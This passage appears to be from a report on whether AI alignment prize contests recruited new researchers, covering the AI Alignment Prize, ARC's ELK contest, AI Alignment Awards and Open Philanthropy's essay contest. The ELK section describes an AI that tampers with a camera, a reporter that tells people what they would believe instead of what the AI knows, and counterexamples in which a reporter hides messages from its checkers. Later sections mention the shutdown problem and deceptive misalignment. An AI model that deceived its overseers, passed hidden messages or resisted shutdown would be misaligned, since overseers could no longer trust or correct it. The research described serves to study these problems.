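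Kosoy also credited the prize with prompting her essay. She usually didn't like to publish anything without substantial theorems, but an essay without them seemed suitable for this contest. In hindsight she thought writing it had been worth her time regardless of the prize.

Both were already at MIRI, so the prize seems to have persuaded two professionals to publish ideas they had held back as unfinished or too informal. This may have helped newcomers indirectly, since a clear essay on what a researcher is working on and why is much easier to start from than a set of theorems.

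The comment most relevant to recruitment came from a reader who had ignored the first call. The list of first-round winners prompted this person to put some effort into alignment, though they did not fully understand why. They ruled out the money, and also feedback, which they could already get on the forum. They guessed that the prize was a sign to amateurs that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. They had also once argued with one of the winners on LessWrong and come away thinking of that winner as an equal.

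One first-round entrant had been thinking about an idea for several months and wrote it up because of the contest. They won nothing, and entered the second round early, hoping for feedback before the deadline. Another reader, urged by name to enter the second round, began reading the philosophical literature on reference (how words and thoughts pick out things in the world) but found nothing worth posting about and dropped the idea. That is a reasonable result for a test of whether someone suits a topic, and the organisers paid nothing for it.

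Other people stayed away or gave up, and some explained why in comments under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last announcement. One commenter had felt in the second round that the winning entries were more polished than anything they could realistically produce. They would probably have stopped there if the prize had been their only reason for working on alignment. They guessed that about 30 others had tried once and been discouraged in the same way. That figure is only the difference between the first and last entry counts, so it assumes that everyone who stopped had the same reason. The commenter's own experience is better evidence, and the TopCoder studies had nothing like it.

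Several others told similar stories. One considered writing something for the prize but in the end did no extra work. The commenter who complained that the money went to established people had forgotten about the prize until the closing announcement. A member of the LessWrong team expected a winning entry to take about a month, which a full-time job did not allow. This commenter saw no winner on the list of awards who had a full-time project outside alignment, and suggested smaller prizes for good attempts that did not win.

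The first round's six winners included two unaffiliated people who had written blog posts. That list drew in one reader, who said at the time that they would have tried to submit something had they realised that blog posts counted. The second round's top prize went to a 67-page paper by two academics, and that list put another reader off. A newcomer could easily see people like themselves in the first list and a competition for professionals in the second. Two readers' reactions can't establish this, but an organiser could act on it with little effort by featuring at least one short entry from someone outside the profession in every announcement.

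Like McKenzie's business owners, Garrabrant and Kosoy may have overestimated how much a prize helped them, and they were talking to the people who had just paid them. Garrabrant's account is more credible because readers could compare the old version of his post with the new one. The people who gave up had nothing to gain by saying so, but they may have found it more comfortable to blame the contest's winners than their own lack of ideas. All these accounts come from people who still read the forum, so they leave out entrants who lost in the first round and never came back.

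### Alexander Turner

Of the winners, Turner came closest to being a recruit. He was the molecule design student discussed earlier among the hard cases, and he won with an idea he called whitelisting. An AI system often does damage unrelated to its task, such as knocking over a vase on the way to fetch something. Whitelisting penalizes the system for any kind of change to the world that is not on a list of permitted changes.

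Turner corrected the LessWrong team member's assumption that every winner could give alignment their full attention. He had developed whitelisting in his spare time, and during the school year he still had no research funding and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. He thought about whitelisting on walks, in the shower and in dull classes, but he came up with the central idea within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems*, a widely read 2016 paper on unsolved problems in AI safety.

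Turner wrote his second piece in response to Demski's comment that the worst fault of whitelisting was "clinginess", the tendency of such a system to interfere with other people to stop changes that are not on the list. He thought that solving this might take all summer, but he found a solution in about 5 hours, beginning on a flight. He then spent 3 hours making it more formal and 5 improving the presentation. The total was 13 hours, while the LessWrong team member had expected to need a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because Turner had already spent months on the subject.

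In the fourth round, Turner won one of the two first prizes, worth $7,500, for a different way of limiting side effects. Demski, his earlier critic, shared the other with Garrabrant.

The prize did not bring Turner to alignment, since his work on whitelisting began with his CHAI application and a comment from Demski prompted the second piece. Even if he spent the rest of his career on alignment, that would be weak evidence that the prize had recruited him. It probably helped him in other ways. He was a student without research funding, and he received $7,500 and a share of $10,000. Potential employers and supervisors could see that established researchers had twice judged his work among the best submitted. The prize may also have encouraged him to continue, though he gives most of the credit to the problem itself.

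The other winners' later careers are even weaker evidence about recruitment. At least seven of the fourteen were working for a research organisation when they first won, and most of the rest had already written about alignment. Garrabrant and Kosoy would probably have done their later work on alignment without a prize. A later job in alignment would be more informative in Maxwell's and Zhu's cases, but each won only once, for $2,000 and $1,000 respectively, and it would be hard to argue that sums that small decided a career.

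### Why the prize closed

The organisers ended the contest because participation had fallen in every round. Slepnev suggested closing it, and the others agreed. His main reason was that working on a project that wasn't growing was not fun, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. He thought novelty had attracted many people to the first two rounds and had then worn off. Offering ten times the money might have helped, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

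Slepnev also thought that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige was the stronger motive. But prestige depends partly on how many people take part, so each fall in entries would make the next round less attractive. A commenter disagreed, arguing that fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should settle above zero. The commenter wanted to run the prize for longer and cancel it only if a round produced nothing worth rewarding.

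The entry counts support Slepnev, at least for the period the prize ran. The share of entries that won an award rose from about 15% in the first round to 40% in the last, and the average prize money per entry rose about fivefold, yet people entered at a much lower rate. Entrants couldn't know the odds in advance, and the organisers raised the prize totals for the first two rounds only after seeing the entries, so the improvement may not have been obvious to potential entrants. Even so, after a round with 12 entries, the next should have looked like a good bet to anyone mainly interested in the money.

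The early success probably came partly from a backlog of unfinished ideas. Garrabrant had an old draft, and another first-round entrant had an idea that had been waiting for months. The first call could draw on years of such material, while later calls had to rely mostly on what people had produced since the previous one. If so, the organisers mistook a one-time surge in entries for a normal level of interest. One commenter similarly said that the first rounds had set expectations too high and that the last two looked like a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size.

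LessWrong lists the demands on the organisers' time as one of two bottlenecks, along with the lack of prestige. Judges had to read every entry, and the organisers sent many entrants individual feedback. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month and asked readers to pester him if he didn't. Several did, and one later searched his posts since January and did not find the write-up.

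Commenters proposed many replacements for the prize. One was a flat prize of a few thousand dollars that each person could win only once, after which past winners would earn smaller sums by mentoring new ones. This would have given insiders a reason to bring in others. One critic objected that people able to mentor were the scarcest resource in the field and that most were already mentoring, so paying them would mainly take them away from research. The critic suggested that mentors take on teams rather than individuals, that beginners help one another, and that researchers in other fields teach general research skills. Mentors may not have been quite as scarce as the critic thought, since Kosoy offered about 4 hours a week to new researchers, especially any who wanted to work on her agenda, and asked how to let them know.

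Someone who was apparently one of the organisers replied to Turner's account of working in his spare time, saying they had taken up alignment in much the same way. They concluded that the money would do more good bringing people into the field than rewarding the best work. They thought a competition was probably the wrong way to do this, because "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. A further comment suggested surveying the applicants, since one person's experience might not be typical.

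## The ELK prize, 2022: a contest run to find staff

Paul Christiano, who had funded the AI Alignment Prize, later headed his own research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. At the start of 2022 it had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more. That January and February, ARC offered prizes for ideas on the problem its researchers were working on, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Unlike the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, who had no jobs to offer, ARC was hiring while it judged entries.

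### Getting a model to say what it knows

ELK aims to make a model report what it knows, even when a human judge would believe something else. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, explained the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), using ARC's example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what its camera will show. A thief, or the AI itself, might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after someone has taken it. If the AI correctly predicted the faked picture, it must in some sense know about the tampering. ARC wants to train a *reporter*, a component that uses that knowledge to answer people's questions. But people can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and in those cases two very different reporters give the same answers. A *direct translator* says what the AI knows, while a *human simulator*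 says what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers differ only when the picture fools the person, which is when an honest answer matters most. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, jokes that a human simulator asked for a superintelligent insight would blame all problems on people the questioner already dislikes.

### Proposals and counterexamples

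ARC treats this research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter to be honest, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the same training would produce a human simulator. Contest entrants played the builder and could win without solving the problem. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample that ARC had already published. A promising proposal that ARC had not considered, or that took a new idea to break, could earn $50,000.

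The published counterexamples depended on nine assumptions about how badly things might go. For instance, honest translation might take vastly more computation than imitating a person, the AI might predict what a person will believe before it knows the truth, and some tampering might leave no trace that any later investigation could find. An entrant had to design for the case where all nine were true, or argue that they could not all be true at once.

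The table shows how some of the proposals fared.

| Proposed training | Why it might work | How ARC broke it | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward answers that change with the AI's internal state | A human simulator answers the same way whenever the picture is the same | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the picture | Honourable mention |
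| Reward answers that help a second AI | Honest answers carry useful information | The reporter hides messages in its choice of words | Honourable mention |
| The same, with restricted wording and checks for consistency | Hiding messages becomes much harder | The reporter hides them in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon | Prize |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes too fast to see | The AI may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning | Prize |
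| Train reporters for a series of slightly stronger AIs | Staying honest takes only a small change each time | A stronger AI may start predicting in an entirely new way, and imitating people may then be easier | Prize |

The second and third rows show how ARC decided what earned a prize. ARC thought a reporter could almost always hide messages in its wording, so breaking the simple version required no new assumption, and the entrant received $1,000. To break the improved version, ARC had to assume that the world contains enough uncheckable detail to carry a hidden message. It counted this as a substantial extra assumption and awarded a prize.

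### Why the game suited a recruiter

Entering the contest was much like working at ARC, where researchers also spent their time proposing training methods and looking for ways to break them. A few days on an entry would show someone whether they enjoyed the work, and ARC could see from the entry whether the person could keep nine awkward assumptions in mind and notice which one defeated their own idea. ARC and the entrant would both learn much less from a well-written essay on the importance of alignment.

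The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was advertising for researchers at the same time. In *ARC is hiring!*, it said that people should apply above all if they were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in its report on ELK. Applicants needed no research background, and they might be an especially good fit if they already had ideas for ELK, "even if they don't work". The advert and the contest therefore asked for much the same thing, but contest entrants did not have to claim to be good enough for the job.

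The rules also let ARC see more than finished entries. ARC promised to try to answer every clarifying question, however naive. If it had time, it would also reply to rough outlines, saying whether an idea might qualify and what it still had to address. Karnofsky thought that much of what ARC needed in a recruit was the persistence to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense, which a recruiter could observe over email. ARC also rewarded entrants for acting as breakers, by offering larger prizes for proposals that came with new counterexamples.

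ARC judged entries against a standard instead of ranking them, which may have made the contest less discouraging than most. The rules did not limit the number of winners, and one person's success did not directly reduce anyone else's prize. But if several people submitted a similar idea, ARC could publish it with a counterexample that all later proposals would have to survive, which gave people a reason to enter early.

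The judging was less exact than the rules suggest. Any careful reader can check whether a counterexample defeats a proposal, but it is harder to say whether the counterexample is new. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center admits to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warns that missing out on a prize was not a consistent signal about the value of a proposal. One entrant commented on the results that their own idea seemed hardly different from one of the winning strategies, and asked where they had gone wrong. The contest was therefore better at finding some promising people than at ruling others out, and a newcomer who did not win and decided that they had no talent for the work could easily have been mistaken.

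### Good candidates who ruled themselves out

ARC said in its rules that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. Karnofsky said the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC", which feared that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The two aims are compatible, since people who understand the problem well are more likely to be worth hiring.

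A contest could plausibly help with this difficulty. Entering one risks less embarrassment than applying for a job, and someone who wins $5,000 has evidence that they underrated themselves. But Karnofsky expected that just about anyone who tried this contest would find it time-consuming, difficult and confusing, that most would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and that many would lack the background to follow it at all. The warning was fair, because the report was long and dense, but people inclined to rule themselves out were probably the most likely to think it applied to them.

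Karnofsky entered as well. He had next to no formal technical education and had never written machine learning code, though he had read an online guide to neural networks. He spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about it on walks and getting feedback on rough ideas, and didn't think he was on track for a prize. He then spent about as long again and produced proposals that ARC would have awarded $15,000 if his seat on its board hadn't made him ineligible. Only one person earned more in the first round. Karnofsky was not excited about the proposals as progress on alignment, but he had learned enough to argue with the report in detail, which was what he had wanted.

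Karnofsky's experience was not that of a typical beginner. He had talked at length with Christiano about AI, and had reviewed a draft of the report and asked for clarifications. Few software engineers in another city could have done either. Still, his result suggests that someone who reasoned well and could get questions answered needed little specialist knowledge for ELK. He thought a general technical background was probably very important for anyone hoping to be hired, but a background in alignment was not.

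### 197 proposals

In the first of two rounds of judging, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, all submitted before 14 January, and awarded $70,000 (the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*). The announcement gives the number of winners as eight but lists only seven people, possibly because Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with Holly Mandel.

| First-round winner | Award |
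| --- | --- |
| Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| P, who asked to remain anonymous | $10,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |

Another 167 proposals arrived by the deadline in mid-February. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize. The average of roughly $1,400 per proposal comes to about $46 to $70 an hour for someone who spent as long as Karnofsky, although many other entrants probably needed more time.

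The number of entries grew during the contest, whereas entries to the AI Alignment Prize had fallen. The ELK contest lasted only weeks, so it did not have to attract people a third or fourth time. Larger prizes, a clearly stated problem and the interest of Berkeley's AI safety community probably helped too. One participant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, recalled that ELK was among the main topics of conversation in January and February, that people traded strategies over lunch and dinner, and that some went on weekend retreats to work on it.

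ARC did not award the $50,000 prize, and the problem remained unsolved. ARC said that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, but that most explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. These results would disappoint a funder buying ideas, but they mattered less to a recruiter, because a candidate who independently reaches ideas that professional researchers have already had and rejected is doing well. ARC had planned from the start to pay for such work.

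When ARC announced the contest, it also gave four people a total of $11,000 for ELK proposals they had already made. One of them estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Viteri, and he asked ARC to give Viteri 25% of his prize. He explained the figure in a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It is based on the Shapley value, which divides a joint result by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri's comment came first, it would add nothing, because it would not produce a proposal on its own. If it came second, it would raise the chance of the proposal from a half to one. The average of these two contributions is a quarter, though this depends on his guess about how likely he was to have the idea without the comment. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal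 of his own.

### Sam Marks, Jacob Hilton and the other winners

Besides P., the two announcements name 32 prize winners. Marks and Hilton have the best-documented careers, and they entered the contest from very different positions.

Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics. His Harvard home page, *Samuel Marks*, describes his research on *p*-adic Hodge theory, a branch of pure mathematics with no obvious connection to AI. His winning idea required similar internal states to produce similar answers (see the table of proposals). He imagined a thief raising a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the whole movement fell between two frames. An honest reporter would describe the last two attempts in almost the same way, but a human simulator would claim on the last one that the diamond was safe. ARC listed nobody else under this strategy.

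That summer Marks was a fellow at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. He finished his doctorate in May 2023 and became a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University, where he studied the internal workings of language models. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty in AI models and how to oversee them, according to the MATS page *Sam Marks*.

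If Marks had published nothing on alignment before January 2022, he was a newcomer, and the order of events is consistent with the contest having recruited him. It is also consistent with him having already decided to leave pure mathematics and entered the contest as one step among several. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* explains that MATS applicants had to answer selection questions set by the mentors, so the fellowship could well have accepted him without the prize. ARC's contest did at least identify someone with unusual ability before he had any public career in the field, but ARC did not get him as a permanent researcher.

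Hilton did join ARC. He had a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and had worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. On 17 January 2022, three days after the first-round cut-off, he published a long post on truthful language models as preparation for aligning more powerful AI. That August, in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, he still described himself as an OpenAI employee, so he was almost certainly an insider when he entered. By June 2023 he had become the third permanent member of ARC's theory team. He later served as its executive director, a role Christiano now holds.

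Several other winners had a record in the field. Abram Demski and John Maxwell had both won the AI Alignment Prize. Maxwell and Ramana Kumar were among the four people ARC had paid for earlier ELK proposals. Beth Barnes was a MATS mentor by the spring of 2022, and Victoria Krakovna, who shared a prize with Kumar and Vikrant Varma, was one by that autumn, alongside three winners of the AI Alignment Prize (*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*). People seldom go from beginner to mentor in a few months. With Hilton, that makes six insiders among the 33 prizewinners. The true number is surely higher, because this count includes only people whose earlier work is easy to establish.

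### People who never won

The clearest account of the contest drawing someone into AI safety is about a person who is not on the list of winners. The participant who had recently moved to Berkeley invited a friend from a university effective altruism group (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) to come and work on ELK together. The friend got to know people working on AI safety, moved to Berkeley to learn technical skills, and was later a research resident at Anthropic. The participant thought the contest had greatly sped this up, but was unsure whether or when the friend would otherwise have had the chance to come.

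This is one friend's memory of another's career, and someone already in an effective altruism group would probably have heard about AI safety anyway. It is still better evidence of recruitment than a winner's job title, since the friend went to Berkeley because of the contest and the rest followed from that trip. The participant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK. Nobody seems to have followed them up. The participant also saw a possible downside in having so many newcomers think about the same problem, which may have left fewer of them with independent ideas.

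### Did ARC find its staff?

ARC has not said, either in its results or in its later job adverts, how many entrants it interviewed, tried out or hired because of the contest. Its permanent theory team grew from two members in January 2022 to three in June 2023, when *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* also mentioned between zero and three temporary members at a time. Hilton was the only addition, so the contest can account for at most one permanent hire in that period, unless someone joined and left in between. Of the five full-time researchers on ARC's current staff page, only Hilton won an ELK prize.

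Barnes also went to ARC, where she led the evaluations team that later became METR, a separate organisation that tests what AI models can do. But she and Christiano had been colleagues at OpenAI, and Hilton had also worked there on problems close to ARC's, so ARC didn't need a public contest to know about either of them. Hilton may have learned from the contest that he liked ARC's kind of problem, or ARC may have learned how he approached it. Either could have led to his hiring without the contest having recruited him to the field.

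ARC also had an ordinary hiring process, so an entrant who joined might have done so by applying. In an early version of its advert, *ARC is hiring*, ARC planned to start interviewing on 3 January 2022 and to follow the interviews with a paid day-long work sample. ARC could have asked entrants on the contest form whether they had applied or would have considered applying. Their answers would have shown whether the contest reached the people ARC feared it was losing.

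The prizes totaled about one year's salary for a researcher at ARC, which was offering $150,000 to $400,000. One good hire whom ARC would otherwise have missed could easily have justified that expense, not counting the time two researchers spent reading 197 proposals instead of working on the problem. If ARC gained only a somewhat better view of people it already knew, the price was high, though the contest also taught many people about alignment.

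The contest was less useful for choosing among the best entrants because many of their proposals were similar. At least 17 of the 33 prizewinners won with a version of the same idea, which was to make the reporter useful to a second AI. An employer choosing one or two people from that group would have had to compare how well they developed the idea, or interview them.

By mid-2023 ARC's work on ELK had moved towards formal mathematics, and it wanted people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a short phone call and spent a day at the office. Many would then come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to stay. It later said that most of its team had first joined as visitors. Over a visit of several weeks, an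 employer can see how someone gets stuck and recovers, which is mostly not visible in a contest entry.

ARC still saw a use for prizes. In the same 2023 advert, it pointed readers to some problems in matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers), which it considered more appropriate for prizes because they were unusually difficult, self-contained and precisely stated. Most of its other research problems were less formal, and for those it relied on visits.

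## Open prizes for alignment ideas and essays, 2022–2023

Unlike ARC, the organisers of three other contests in 2022 and 2023 had no jobs to offer their best entrants. They differed in how much they expected an outsider to know. AI Alignment Awards set two unsolved research problems and hoped that people new to the field would attempt them. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted essays that would change its own staff's minds about AI, and paid its winners much more. Students at Berkeley ran the smallest of the three, in which entrants only had to explain somebody else's research clearly.

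### AI Alignment Awards and its judges

In November 2022, AI Alignment Awards opened a contest to anyone, with prizes of up to $100,000. One of its two problems was goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that lets people turn it off. The organisers expected people who reasoned well about these problems to be well suited to alignment research, and told readers who had never done such research that they were the "main target audience".

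The format suited beginners. Entrants first sent in about 500 words, and the organisers asked for more if an entry was promising, so entrants could get a reaction before spending weeks on an idea. But the website also had outdated rules with a different word limit and deadline, which the organisers replaced only after a reader asked about them. Another reader asked whether people who already worked on alignment full-time should stay out. The organisers encouraged them to enter, so newcomers had to compete with them for the same prizes.

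The choice of judges caused the longest argument. The judges were Nate Soares, who ran a research organisation and was first author of the paper that set out the shutdown problem; Lauro Langosco, a Cambridge doctoral student who was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation; Richard Ngo of OpenAI; and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. A commenter called Jan skimmed their publication records and found that the four had one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference between them. Jan did not doubt that they could judge the entries well, but worried that a machine learning researcher from outside the field would see a community that had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not persuade a single senior researcher to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI safety prize, agreed. He expected large sums, subjective criteria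 and judges from a small circle to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

The organisers answered that they had picked the judges from the very few people who had thought hard about either problem. They had shown the plan to several machine learning researchers, who had not called it extremely weird. They also said they had not designed the contest to attract established researchers, and that other groups were running contests for that purpose. Jan was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in Jan's laboratory would react badly if they looked up the judges.

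Neither side had much evidence, since the organisers did not say whom they had consulted and Jan's figure was a guess about colleagues nobody had asked. But the organisers' reply assumed that established researchers and newcomers are different people, when a machine learning professor who has never worked on AI safety is both, and most of a typical laboratory is new to the field too. If InnoCentive is any guide, outsiders with advanced training in a neighbouring subject are the most likely to win, and Jan's objection was that the panel would put these people off. As Jan pointed out, adding one senior judge would have taken little effort.

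Koen, a researcher who had written several papers on the shutdown problem, was more concerned about the judges' taste. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how more modest proposals would fare. He also thought that calling a contest for 500-word essays a research contest might offend working researchers, though he objected less once the organisers explained that longer work would follow. He volunteered to join the panel. In the end, Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the final round, and Langosco helped judge the first.

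### Who won the awards

AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and announced the results in July 2023. It gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and reported five honourable mentions of $1,000 each, though it lists six people for them. The final prizes totalled $61,000, and none was close to $100,000. Open Philanthropy, which funded the contest, records a grant of $75,000.

The organisers did not publish affiliations. The table gives what the winners' own pages and the contest entries establish.

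| Winner | Award | Position around entry | Earlier AI safety work | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Philosophy fellow, Center for AI Safety | Yes, probably | Postdoctoral associate, MIT |
| Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Independent alignment researcher |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
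| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Research team | Yes, probably | Unclear |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Doctoral student in philosophy, Michigan | Yes | Finishing the same doctorate |

Perez and his co-authors entered a finished paper on using language models to write tests for other language models. They had generated 154 sets of test questions and paid crowdworkers to check them, which is too much work for a spare-time project. Perez had been an adviser to the project, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

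That leaves at most four newcomers among the ten named winners, and the true number is probably lower. Wentworth credited one of the four, Ruthenis, with an "unusually strong grasp" of one part of the alignment problem, which suggests that Ruthenis had been reading about it for some time. If all four were newcomers, newcomers won $34,000 of the $61,000 and made up a larger share of the winners than in the AI Alignment Prize, where at most three of fourteen were newcomers.

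Soares wrote the comments on the two largest shutdown prizes, worth $27,000 together. Both went to theorems about what a rational agent would have to give up to accept being shut down, and Thornley presented his theorems as more general versions of those in Soares's own paper. The contest had asked for work building on that paper, so the two prizes are weak proof that the judges preferred work like their own, though Koen might have taken them that way. The prize for the team's paper also counts against that view, since testing language models doesn't require a scientific revolution.

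The judges' comments show that they would pay for understanding a problem as well as for solving it. Wentworth did not think Ruthenis's proposal itself was particularly promising. He found the main idea in de Font-Reaulx's paper new and interesting, but saw little technical development of it. Paying for such entries suits an organiser looking for recruits. ARC had likewise paid for ELK proposals that did not solve the problem.

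### Two philosophers who moved towards AI

Thornley is the clearest case of a winner who changed field. According to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* page, he finished a doctorate there in 2022, and his publications up to 2023 were on topics such as how to compare populations of different sizes. In an old forum profile, EJT (his initials) wrote that his work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations but would mostly be about AI from then on. He now describes himself as a philosopher who has switched to AI safety full-time. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* page lists MIT as his employer and the shutdown problem as his main project. He was still publishing on AI alignment in July 2026.

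The prize probably did not recruit Thornley. In 2023 he was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. The centre's *Elliott Thornley* page lists among his research a paper on shutdown theorems, which grew out of the first half of his contest entry. The centre was therefore probably already paying him to work on the problem when he entered, which would make him an insider by the definition used here. In explaining why he chose his present work, he mentions how hard it is to settle the big philosophical questions about AI and how little AI researchers want such work, but he does not mention a prize. The award may still have shown him that people in the field valued his work.

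De Font-Reaulx had an even longer record. His CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists a 2018 research internship at the Governance of AI Project in Oxford, where he worked on a report about authoritarian governments' use of AI. In 2022 he won about $2,300 for a paper at a workshop on machine learning safety. He was therefore an insider and, counting both contests, a repeat winner. In the year he won the $5,000 prize, Open Philanthropy also gave him $44,770 so that he could work on AI safety instead of teaching for two semesters. In 2025 another funder paid for a semester's work on whether AI systems could be sentient. On the Future of Life Institute's *Paul de Font-Reaulx* page, he attributes his growing concern to improvements in language models and to his research, which had found a surprising overlap between models of human thought and the design of artificial agents.

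Ruthenis, a prize winner, has stayed in alignment without an employer. A recent copy of his forum profile shows him looking for additional funders, from $1,000 upwards. He also offers $5 to $100 to anyone who finds a hole in his research plans.

The best testimony that the contest mattered is an entrant's comment under the results that taking part had been worth it because it "forced me to read more" about how complex the alignment problem is. Another reader first heard of the contest when the winners were announced and asked when the next one would be.

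### Essays to change a funder's mind

Open Philanthropy's contest replaced one that the Future Fund, a grantmaker linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had announced in September 2022 for arguments against its assumptions about AI. The fund had collapsed by November, and Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a smaller contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on one of two questions. The first was how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, would exist by 2043. The second was how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of AGI, if someone built it by 2070.

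Two thirds of an essay's marks depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees whose estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that nobody could tailor an essay to one person's opinions, and pointed entrants to its published research as a guide to what the panel believed. This was a sensible way to find the best criticism, but newcomers had to learn the funder's views before they had much chance of changing them.

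*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions and six winning essays by eight people, who shared $225,000.

| Winner | Award | Main source of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Interest rates in financial markets |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | A debate within alignment about evolution |
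| David Wheaton | $37,500 | A debate within alignment about deceptive AI |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Past events comparable to the arrival of AGI |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Theory of AI that imitates people |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Statistical treatment of uncertain forecasts |

Half of the winning essays brought a method from economics, forecasting or statistics to a question that alignment researchers had mostly argued about in their own terms, which is what supporters of open contests hope for. But the winners were not necessarily new to the field. Halperin and Cohen had both commented on Schukraft's first announcement within two days, so they were already reading the forum where the funder's staff and critics talked to each other. Cohen was probably an insider. He later revised his essay with Marcus Hutter, who had won the AI Alignment Prize five years earlier, and *Superintelligent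 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a Michael Cohen, almost certainly the same man, at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy published no affiliations for any of the eight and had no reason to record who was new, because it was not paying to attract new people.

Some of the winners were unlikely recruits anyway. Wheaton argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively misaligned by default, and Cohen argued that one way of building them is probably safe. People who reach such conclusions have less reason than others to leave their jobs for AI safety, though a funder should still want to hear from them.

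Readers wanted to know whether the essays had changed the funder's views. In the discussion under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft advised against reading the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that a contest for the best challenges to the funder's view would naturally reward people more sceptical of AI risk than the funder. One reader, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, did not understand why it had come top. They expected the authors' and judges' efforts to go to waste, because outsiders could not tell which arguments the judges had found useful.

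Open Philanthropy made its largest single award, $75,000, outside the contest. The money went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts had debated the risks to humanity. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, so it judged that an organisation it knew well had done better than all 135 entrants.

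### People who will never hold a funded post

In a comment on Schukraft's first announcement, Dan Oblinger suspected that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, ten qualified people had ideas to contribute but would probably never get such funding. He argued that prizes could draw on this larger group at little cost. He thought the usual rule that entries must be new put them at a disadvantage, because people with other jobs develop ideas slowly and need criticism from full-time researchers along the way. He proposed that judges instead exclude only the parts of an entry that had already won prize money.

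The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, but the argument does not depend on it. If the argument is right, looking up winners' jobs a few years later will miss much of what a contest achieves, because a software engineer who writes one useful paper a year will still be a software engineer. A better test would be whether such people keep writing.

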